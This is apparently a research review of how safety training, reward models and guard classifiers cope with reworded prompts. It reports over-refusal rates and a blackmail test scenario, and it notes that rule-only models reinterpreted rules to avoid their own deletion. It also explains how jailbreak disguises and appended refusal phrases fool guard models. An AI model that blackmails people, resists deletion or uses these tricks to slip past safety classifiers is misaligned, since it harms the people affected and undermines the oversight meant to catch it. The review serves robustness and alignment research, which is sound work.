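*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares SFT on answers alone with SFT on reasons and answers, using the same 20,000 examples for both. It also tests ORPO, a preference-tuning method. All three methods start from base models.

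The evaluation used two kinds of attack. The StrongREJECT test used 60 harmful requests, each put directly and in six fixed disguises, such as role-play or missing vowels. The WildJailbreak test used 2,000 adversarial prompts with much more varied wording. XSTest measured over-refusal with harmless requests that sound alarming, along the lines of "How do I kill the weeds in my drive?"

| Model and training | Unsafe, fixed disguises | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
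|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, answers only | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, with reasons | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B, answers only | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, with reasons | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, answers only | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasons | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
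| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Training on reasons reduced unsafe answers to prompts disguised with fixed templates by four-fifths for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. On WildJailbreak, it improved Gemma's results by less than six points and made no clear difference to the other two models. Results on a handful of templates may therefore not predict how a model handles varied wording.

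Reasons had a more consistent effect on over-refusal, which fell in all three models. Over-refusal also tests sensitivity to wording, since a model that refuses to discuss killing weeds is reacting to the word "killing" rather than the request. Learning why ordinary instructions are safe seems to have helped the models distinguish the wording from the request. However, Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so they could have missed refusals that a reasoning model worded differently.

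In Nguyen and colleagues' study, ORPO gave the fewest unsafe answers in every comparison but refused about a third of the harmless requests. Its success may be largely due to the training data, since it came last of four preference-tuning methods in Janiak and colleagues' study. Nguyen and colleagues present the training data as matched, but ORPO needs pairs of answers, and they trained it on 11,179 examples drawn from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Training on more safety data and fewer ordinary instructions would make a model more cautious under almost any method.

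Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the circuit, or set of components, that produces refusal. They found each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In all three model families, the directions after SFT on answers and after ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training on reasons. They take this as a sign that training on reasons produces a distinct kind of refusal.

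The difference could simply reflect what each model is about to write. After reading a harmful prompt, a model trained on reasons is about to start reasoning, while the other two are about to refuse, so their internal activity should differ even if they recognise harm in the same way. Training on reasons also did not spread refusal over more of the network. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped individual components' activity between prompts, one component in the reason-trained Llama had a normalised effect of 0.90, while the dominant component after SFT on answers had an effect of 0.33 in the opposite direction.

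Small differences in these results deserve little weight. When Nguyen and colleagues ran an ORPO-trained Gemma twice under the same conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusals to answers.

### Laboratory work on teaching reasons

Anthropic tested the idea on its own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), which studied agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful action on its own initiative while carrying out a task. Training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. The most effective training had Claude explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it fuller descriptions of its intended character.

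Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports results from a test in which the model can blackmail someone. Training on good responses alone cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses brought it down to 3%. Three million tokens of advice to users facing moral dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. The advice conversations looked nothing like the test, so what the model learned from them was not tied to a particular setting.

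A companion study by Anthropic tested a method called Model Spec Midtraining. Before fine-tuning, the model trains on documents that explain the values in its specification, the developer's written account of how it should behave. In a deliberately trivial experiment, two models learned different values this way and then received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences. A model might prefer a local cheese, for instance, because the cheese is local or because it is cheap. Each model extended its preferences to books, transport and art according to the values it had learned before fine-tuning.

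The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that specifications that gave reasons generalised better than lists of rules. Models given only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. But vague advice to behave like an ethical human did worse than concrete guidance. The researchers haven't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, and they studied only one kind of misalignment.

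OpenAI has a similar aim. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's specification around five values, on the grounds that models need to understand people's intentions and values when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring training methods to teach these values and will publish results later. So far this is only a stated aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the specification.

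Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach what to do in hard cases. Easy examples are also a problem for training on reasons. When every consideration points the same way, a model that has grasped the principle will give the same answer as one that has matched a pattern, so neither training nor testing on such examples can distinguish the two.

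### The objection that models learn only what counts as compliant

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that Constitutional AI teaches principles at all. The training generates answers, critiques them and rewards the revisions, so Spizzirri argues that a model learns which answers count as compliant ("the surface grammar of compliance") rather than what the constitution means. A principle such as "Be helpful and harmless" also doesn't settle what to do when the two aims conflict. The model has to learn some way of weighing them from the examples, and nobody can inspect what it learns.

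Any limited set of examples fits many rules. Spizzirri traces the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do, but it also arises where no moral question is involved, as when a model learns from photographs what counts as a stain. People also learn most concepts from examples. The learner needs to settle on a rule that still works in cases the examples don't cover.

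Spizzirri also compares a calculator with a lookup table that returns 2 for "1+1". Both give the same output, but only the calculator adds, and asking for "one plus one" or 3+4 would soon reveal the difference. Rewording a request can similarly test whether a model has learned a safety principle, and the models trained on bare refusals often fail this test. Klerings and colleagues' model, which had seen safety examples only as commands, failed on most conditionals.

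Spizzirri's larger argument is that no fixed specification can be enough, because AI will change the world so much that concepts such as consent and transparency change their meaning. Spizzirri distinguishes this from ordinary distribution shift, which developers can in principle detect and correct by retraining. A new wording of an old request is ordinary distribution shift, so the argument doesn't extend to rewording.

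The cheese experiment is the best reply to the objection that models learn only which answers count as compliant. If that were so, two models fine-tuned on identical answers should have generalized from them in the same way. They generalized differently because they had first learned different reasons for the answers. Spizzirri could respond that the explanatory documents simply supply a richer pattern to match, but the disagreement would then be about how far that pattern generalizes, which an experiment can measure.

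Results so far are mixed. Training on reasons generalized well in the cheese and blackmail experiments, but those changed the situation rather than the wording of a request. In the September comparison, where the wording varied most, Llama still gave unsafe answers to 45% of the WildJailbreak prompts after training on the reasons for refusing.

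## Reward models and safety classifiers that react to wording

In most of these studies, another model scored the answers. Rewording a request can change that model's score as well as the answer. A reward model that reacts to wording can give the worse answer a higher score during training, and a judge model with the same flaw will mismeasure how much the answers changed in a test.

### How reward models score reworded text

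*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which the model should score the better of two answers higher. It used 28 kinds of alteration, though not all suited every question. The paraphrases reworded both the prompt and the answers. For example, a request to name two animals that live in the ocean became one to identify two that inhabit the sea. The table shows accuracy before and after five of the alterations for three of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

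| Alteration | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 90% → 75% | 83% → 70% | 92% → 79% |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 83% → 79% | 92% → 90% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |

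Paraphrasing raised the 8B reward model's error rate from 9% to 25%, a far larger increase than the typing errors caused. Some of that increase may come from the paraphrases rather than the reward model. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. If one answer was better mainly because it was better written, paraphrasing both could have removed the difference.

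The mathematics result is clearer. In the original test, every right answer had its final result in a box and every wrong answer had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats left the mathematics unchanged but lowered these models' performance by 14 to 22 points, so they had been scoring partly on format.

*RMGAP* gives better evidence about prompts because it rewords the prompt and keeps the answers the same. Each reward model ranked four answers under three wordings of the same prompt. The most accurate model that outputs a single score chose the right answer in 70% of pairs, but it kept the same ranking under all three wordings only 58% of the time. Two DPO-trained models used as reward models did so 56% and 59% of the time, although they chose the right answer in only about 55% of pairs. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a reward model is accurate, since one that always ranked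 longer answers higher would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

Rewording a prompt affects training more when it changes how a reward model ranks the answers than when it shifts every answer's score equally, since an equal shift doesn't change which model is best. Suppose a reward model scores cold water higher than hot for treating a wine stain under one wording, but scores hot water higher under another. Reinforcement learning on the second wording would then make the model more likely to recommend hot water, which is bad advice.

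### Training a reward model for consistent scores

Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising a reward model for scoring an answer y and its paraphrase y′ differently. If h is the human rating, the loss for each example is

(r(x, y) − h)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

They set α to 10, which weights consistency heavily. They paraphrased only the answers because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials. The table compares ordinary training with consistency training. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when both the prompt and the answers were paraphrased.

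| Subject | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after all alterations | Loss from paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 |

Consistency training helped with alterations that the reward model had never seen. Its effect on paraphrases was uneven, with large improvements for chat and safety but almost none for difficult chat. On safety, accuracy fell on both the original and the altered questions, so losing less accuracy when questions are altered doesn't mean the reward model is better. The lack of explicit safety examples in the training data probably explains some of this decline.

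The consistent reward model also chose better answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and fine-tuned a model on answers picked this way. A language model judge preferred the results from the consistent reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The same model had also written the paraphrases, so human ratings would be more convincing.

### How a judge's errors change the measured gap

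A judge that misses a larger share of unsafe answers after rewording will understate a real rise in the unsafe-answer rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% on the original prompts and 20% on the reworded ones. The judge never flags a safe answer, but it misses 5% of the unsafe answers to the original prompts and 20% of those to the reworded ones. The measured rates are then 0.95 × 10% = 9.5% and 0.80 × 20% = 16%. The measured rise is 6.5 percentage points, about a third less than the true rise of 10 points.

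If more answers are unsafe before rewording, the same judge can make an increase look like a decrease. When the true rate rises from 40% to 45%, the measured rate falls from 38% to 36%. False alarms can also make the measured rate rise when the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate stays at 10% and the judge misses 5% of unsafe answers both before and after rewording, but its false alarms on safe answers rise from 2% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 11.3% to 18.5%.

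Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found errors of this size in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them unsafe, as lists, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. But the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the unsafe answers when they were rewritten as stories, up from 12%. WildGuard, the judge that Klerings and colleagues used, missed 12%, up from 2%, though this was a change from one answer to six. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer unsafe answers when they were rewritten as stories, but flagged more safe ones. Rewriting answers as lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

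Eiras and colleagues changed the answers rather than the prompts, but rewording a prompt often changes the style of the answer. For example, a question about the past may get a narrative where a command would get a list of steps. The wording of the prompt can therefore affect even a judge that is given only the answer.

If people label a sample of the answers, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, with a margin of error that covers both the test and the labelled sample. If the judge catches a share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the true rate is

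p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

where m is the measured rate. In the example, 16% ÷ 0.80 recovers the true 20%. But if the tester had labelled only answers to the original prompts and used s = 0.95 for both groups, the corrected rates would be 10% and 16.8%, and the correction would recover almost none of the hidden rise.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores for its error rates can go badly wrong when comparing two models. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of a set of biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, with a margin of error too wide to be useful. The margin was wide because the judge was barely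 better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the correction divided by a value of s − f close to zero, which magnifies any error. Comparing original and reworded prompts poses the same problem, because the judge may score one group more accurately than the other.

### Guard models and paraphrased answers

A guard model is a classifier that checks prompts or answers for harmful content, usually to block it. Researchers also use guard models as judges. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on paraphrased answers. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe.

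The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. It was at most 0.8% when a guard had scored the original at 0.75 or higher, but between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, when the original had scored 0.25 or lower. Rewording was therefore much more likely to make an unsafe answer look safe than the reverse. The unsafe group was probably small, since several of its rates are round figures such as 50% and 75%.

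Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and checked that they were equivalent to the originals. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the standard that Pinneri and Louizos set. In one of their examples, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence would let authorised people in, so a guard could reasonably score the two differently, but probably not by that much.

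To make the scores more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of an answer the same target score. They chose a target that a few unusually high scores would not pull upwards. If four paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, the average is 0.34, but their method sets the target at about 0.14. Using the average as the target made the guards consistent mostly by pushing scores towards "safe", which made them less accurate.

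With this method, the average flip rate fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose by about two points for most guards, although both versions of ShieldGemma remained below 50%. The improvement partly carried over to styles not used in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. On those styles, the larger Granite Guardian flipped fewer of the answers it had first scored as clearly unsafe, but its flip rate for clearly safe answers rose from 19% to 27%.

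Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling, which makes a classifier's scores less extreme, sharply cut some flip rates. But scaling keeps every score on the same side of 0.5, so it can't change a label. It only moves answers between the safe, ambiguous and unsafe groups, which changes the rate reported for each group.

### Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

A guard may also classify a harmful answer as harmless because it contains a polite refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the training data. In WildGuardMix, the data used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". Such data gives a guard little training in detecting harmful content that accompanies a refusal.

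Feng and colleagues added standard refusal phrases to harmful answers, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged, and counted how often at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three phrases that weren't refusals.

| Guard | Training data | Verdict changed by a refusal phrase | Verdict changed by another phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
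| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes safe answers that redirect the user or explain the harm, so refusal phrases are a less reliable clue to the label. The two guards trained on it reacted almost the same way to refusal phrases as to the controls. This fits the explanation, although the guards differ in more than their training data. Four other guards, whose training data is undisclosed, had rates between 6% and 18%.

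The weakness may have affected Klerings and colleagues' results on grammatical form, since WildGuard mostly erred there by labelling compliant answers as refusals. If reworded requests draw more answers that mix an apology with real help, WildGuard would mislabel more of them as refusals, and the true differences between grammatical forms would be larger than the published ones.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by switching off 0.7% to 8.6% of each guard's internal components. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and overall accuracy in detecting harm hardly changed. The guards still recognised almost all genuine refusals.

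### Checking the judge in a rephrasing test

A tester can look for these errors by giving the judge the same answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with a reworded one. If the meaning is the same, any change in the verdict comes from the judge. For the main test, the judge should read each answer alongside the original request, so that it applies the same standard to answers from original and reworded prompts. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) read the unaltered request beside each answer.

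Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts and found that the judges did little better than chance. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The test was unusually hard because it included only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered just 1,437 of those 6,642 harmful. Even so, these results show that agreement between judges can't replace human labels. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) got more reliable results from a panel chosen both for agreement with people and for resistance to irrelevant features such as apologetic language.

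People should review every pair in which the verdict changed, since those pairs account for the whole measured difference. They also need to review some pairs in which it didn't, because the judge may have missed unsafe answers there. Suppose the test with true rates of 10% and 20% had 200 prompts. The judge would miss 8 of the 40 unsafe answers to the rewordings. If it also labeled the answers to the matching originals safe, none of those 8 pairs would show a change. A random sample of 50 from the 168 answers to rewordings that it labeled safe would contain only about two of the missed answers.

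Even a fairly large labelled sample gives only a rough correction. If people identify 50 unsafe answers to reworded prompts and the judge caught 40 of them, its true catch rate could be from about 69% to 91%. If the judge then marked 16% of answers unsafe, the true rate would be between about 18% and 23%. With 200 prompts and one rewording of each, it may be simpler for people to label all 400 answers, and Heverin labelled more than eight times as many by hand.

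## Training a model to treat all wordings alike

Trainers who know which wordings a model handles badly can add them to the training data, as in the experiments with past-tense requests, mixed grammatical forms and Gaikwad's adversarial slices. Those experiments don't establish how a model will handle wordings that nobody thought to add. Several newer methods try to address such wordings.

### Adding paraphrases, and why some wordings stay uncovered

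The simplest general remedy is to have a language model reword each training prompt and pair the rewording with the original answer. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, used this as a baseline. They added one paraphrase for each of 10,000 prompts to a set of supervised fine-tuning data, then tested the resulting models on RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 ordinary requests with ten paraphrases each, written by GPT-4 and checked by people. A judge model compared each answer with GPT-4's answer to the original request.

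The extra paraphrases barely helped. Llama-3 8B's win rate on the worst wording of each request rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, while its average over the wordings fell from 15.4% to 13.8%. Choosing harder paraphrases may work better. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of factual questions that kept the meaning but were difficult for models to answer. The fine-tuned model failed on fewer variants of each question, mostly because it more reliably used information it had already learned.

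A finite list of paraphrases can miss many of the ways users phrase their requests. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common phrasings and a trainer collects user prompts at random. After 1,000 prompts, the training set will lack about 37% of the phrasings, because each has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of never appearing. After 3,000 prompts, it will lack about 5%. Real phrasings vary widely in how common they are, and the rare ones take many more prompts to appear.

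Paraphrases from a language model have a worse problem, which is that generating more of them won't add a kind of wording the model never uses. For example, if the model never rewords a prompt as a noun phrase, a million paraphrases won't include one.

Training carries over to some wordings that are not in the training set, but it may still fail for those that the model represents very differently from all the wordings in the set.

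### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Fu and Barez's own method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), simulates paraphrases instead of using written ones. The paraphrases that Llama-2 13B handled worst tended to produce internal activity far from that of the original request, with a correlation of 0.36 between the distance and the drop in answer quality. LAP therefore adds a shift, δ, to the activity in one layer and treats the result as if it came from a distant paraphrase.

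Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and looks for a large shift that hardly changes how well the model predicts the reference answer:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

Here J(δ) is the loss on the reference answer with the shift, J(0) is the loss without it, and ε is a small allowance. The outer loop then keeps the shift fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce J(δ). Ordinary SFT on some of the examples stops the model from drifting from its usual task.

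LAP limits the loss as an awkward substitute for requiring that a paraphrase keep its meaning. When a model handles a paraphrase badly, the right answer becomes less probable and the loss rises. LAP is supposed to fix these cases, but the limit excludes any shift that raises the loss by more than ε. LAP therefore trains mainly on large shifts that the model already handles.

The table gives win rates on RobustAlpaca. The third method trains the model to give the same answer to a prompt and its paraphrase.

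| Training | Llama-3 8B, worst wording | Llama-3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, worst wording | Mistral 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.4% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| SFT with added paraphrases | 1.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Matching answers across paraphrases | 3.1% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| LAP | 2.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 14.1% |

LAP improved the worst-wording rate by 0.5 points on Llama-3, 1.6 on Mistral and 4.0 on Llama-2 13B. With 100 requests, one point equals one request. The Llama-2 test used 40 requests, so its four points amount to fewer than two requests. In another set of runs on Llama-3, LAP's worst-wording rate was 5.0% instead of 2.0%, and that 3-point difference is larger than the 0.5-point improvement Fu and Barez report for the model. The improvements in the worst-wording rate could therefore be noise.

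LAP appears to raise the average win rate more when DPO follows it. Llama-3's average win rate was 24.6% with DPO after ordinary SFT and 31.5% with DPO after LAP. Its win rate on the worst wordings hardly differed, at 4.8% and 5.1%, so a bad wording could still lead to much worse answers.

LAP didn't train on any of the written paraphrases in the test, so the result is fair evidence of transfer, even if the effect is small. General ability hardly changed. The average over six standard tests rose from 59.9% to 60.4% for Llama-3 and fell from 58.7% to 58.4% for Mistral. Fu and Barez measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests and didn't report over-refusal.

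Training Llama-3 to give matching answers across paraphrases produced the highest win rate on the worst wording, but it also lowered the win rate on the best wording by more than 9 points. The gap between the two narrowed by about 11 points, mostly because of that drop.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

In adversarial training, a search finds a damaging version of each training example, and the model then trains on that version. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two ways this can fall short. The search may miss the most damaging change to a prompt, or the training prompts may cover too little of what people write. They class past-tense requests as the second kind of failure, because these are natural sentences missing from the training set rather than strings tailored to one model's weaknesses.

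Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model to improve coverage. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can start from an answer and write prompts that might have led to it. Given the answer "Blot it, then rinse it in cold water", it might write a question about wine on a shirt or a complaint about a clumsy dinner guest.

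Hu and colleagues applied this to harmful answers. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that were most effective on the model they wanted to protect, for a total of 1,600. Training then used the loss

L = log p(y | x + δ) − log p(y_ref | x + δ)

where x is a sampled prompt, y is the harmful answer, y_ref is a refusal, and δ is a shift to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. An inner search chooses δ to raise the loss, and training adjusts the model to lower it, which makes the refusal more likely than the harmful answer even under the shift. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations discourages other changes.

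To justify the sampling, Hu and colleagues prove that

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

R_pop is the average worst-case loss over the real prompts that go with harmful answers, and R_diff is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. For each harmful answer, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of prompts. The average distance must be at most ε.

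The proof uses the fact that if a loss always lies between −M and M, its averages under two distributions can differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between those distributions. Averaging over the harmful answers gives the bound.

If conditionals account for 20% of the real prompts for every harmful answer and the diffusion model never generates any, ε can't be below 0.2. With M = 1, the bound would then allow the two averages to differ by 0.4, so a model could look safe on the sampled prompts and still do much worse on real ones. Hu and colleagues assume that ε is small but don't measure it.

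The training also departs from the theorem's conditions. It uses a fixed set of harmful answers, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution that the theorem describes. The logarithms in the loss are also unbounded unless trainers cap them. The bound therefore gives reason to expect that a better prompt generator will help, but it does not guarantee how the trained model will behave.

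The next table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered. "Search only" is adversarial training without the sampled prompts.

| Model and training | Diffusion-written prompts | Random changes to letters and word order | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, before training | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66.0% |
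| Llama-3 8B, search only | 88% | 0% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3 8B, sampled prompts only | 23% | 88% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, DAT | 32% | 0% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before training | 99% | 98% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, search only | 92% | 11% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 14% | 2% | 18% | 46.4% |

The Llama-3 results support the distinction between the two errors. Training with search alone stopped the random changes but few of the diffusion-written prompts, training with sampled prompts alone did the reverse, and only combining the two methods worked against both.

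The effectiveness of the sampled prompts mattered as much as their number. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion-written prompts fell from 54% to 22%. But when they trained on the 16 least effective prompts, the success rate was 61%, worse than the 54% from training on a single effective prompt.

These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar wordings. DAT stands out on one test, which used the same kind of diffusion-written prompts as its training. Without that test, the competing method MixAT failed on at most 10% of requests on Llama-3, while DAT failed on somewhere between 8% and 18%. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as the motivation for DAT but test neither. They have released their models, so other researchers could run Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense test on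 them fairly easily.

After DAT, both models over-refused heavily, answering fewer than half of the harmless requests. The "search only" Llama-3 model did no better, so the sampled prompts don't seem to be the main cause for Llama-3, but Qwen2.5's answer rate was 8 points lower with DAT than with search alone. General knowledge declined less. Llama-3's score on a broad test stayed at about 64%, while Qwen2.5's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, with larger drops of 3.5 to 4.6 points on two sets of science questions.

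### Anchor Invariance Regularization

DAT adds prompts but does not constrain how a model's results on different prompts relate to one another. A trainer can instead penalise differences directly by adding a term to the objective that grows with the gap between results on two versions of a task. The experiment with matched answers suggests that a model can reduce this gap by getting worse on the version it handles well.

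Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when a question is multiple choice and 60% of the time when the same question is open-ended. Let a and b be these accuracies, and let training maximise

(a + b)/2 − (λ/4)(a − b)²

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty disappears if both accuracies reach 90%, but also if both fall to 60%. With λ = 5, the starting score is 0.75 − 0.1125 = 0.6375. If multiple-choice accuracy drops to 80% and nothing else changes, the score rises to 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Two accuracies of 90% would score 0.90, but training moves in small steps, and making the better version worse may be the easiest step available.

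This happens once λ exceeds 1 ÷ (a − b), which is about 3.3 here. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, prove a general version of the result and propose a one-way target as the solution. Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), replaces the penalty with

λ(b − [a])²

where the brackets mean that each training step treats a as a fixed number. The penalty's gradient then contains no term for lowering a. It pushes the open-ended accuracy towards 90% and leaves the multiple-choice accuracy alone, although the two can still affect each other because they share the model's parameters.

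The multiple-choice version is the "anchor" because a program can check the answer, which keeps the alignment gap between the proxy reward r and the true utility U small. A learned judge scores the open-ended answers and may overrate them. If the judge's scores on open-ended prompts rise above the anchor's, AIR pushes them back down. This helps when the model has learned to exploit the judge's errors, but it would also hold back a model whose open-ended answers had really become better than its multiple-choice ones.

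Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. They combined AIR with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each group of prompts included both checkable and open-ended versions of a task. The open-ended safety prompts used common jailbreak templates. A stronger judge, GPT-4.1, scored the open-ended answers in the final test.

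Their main measure is group accuracy, the share of groups in which the model gets every version right.

| Test | GRPO alone | With symmetric penalty | With AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, out-of-distribution | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning, familiar prompts | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral reasoning, out-of-distribution | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
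| Mathematics, familiar prompts | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics, out-of-distribution | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

Averaged over the three subjects, adding AIR to GRPO raised group accuracy from 56.69% to 69.40% on familiar prompts and from 23.05% to 56.54% on out-of-distribution ones. Wang and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 12.71% in group accuracy and 33.49% in out-of-distribution "consistency", but both figures are percentage-point gains in group accuracy. With another reinforcement learning method, GSPO, the out-of-distribution gain was 24.55 points.

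Group accuracy magnifies improvements, much as a worst-of-k score magnifies failures. On the out-of-distribution safety prompts, ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 88%. If each group had six versions and errors were independent, that rise alone would lift group accuracy from 15% to 46%. The 15-point rise in ordinary accuracy is a better guide to how often a user would notice the difference.

As expected from the algebra, the symmetric penalty halved group accuracy on familiar safety prompts and lowered ordinary accuracy on them from 96.9% to 82.2%. It did little harm in mathematics, where programs can check most answers.

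AIR also brought the model's representations of different versions of a task closer together, reducing their average distance from the centre of their group by 17%. Closer representations would help training carry over between wordings, but Wang and colleagues measured raw distances, which would also shrink if all the model's activity became weaker.

The out-of-distribution test is more convincing than DAT's because Wang and colleagues used different models and procedures to write its prompts. However, they don't say whether any type of jailbreak template was absent from training. Testing on a type deliberately kept out of training would provide stronger evidence.

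The main omission from the results is a test for over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. The training reward favoured polite, constructive refusals, and a model could earn it by refusing every open-ended prompt in the safety set. Accuracy on familiar mathematics stayed near 94%, so the model hadn't begun refusing everything, but that is weak evidence that it would answer questions like the one about weeds. Wang and colleagues also tested no general abilities outside the three training subjects.

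### Consistency training

Consistency training can also work in one direction, teaching a model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue as it treats the plain version. The training target is the model's own answer to the plain prompt, or its internal activity when processing that prompt. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that problems as different as jailbreaks and factual contradictions are failures of consistency between related prompts, and that the same training tools can address them.

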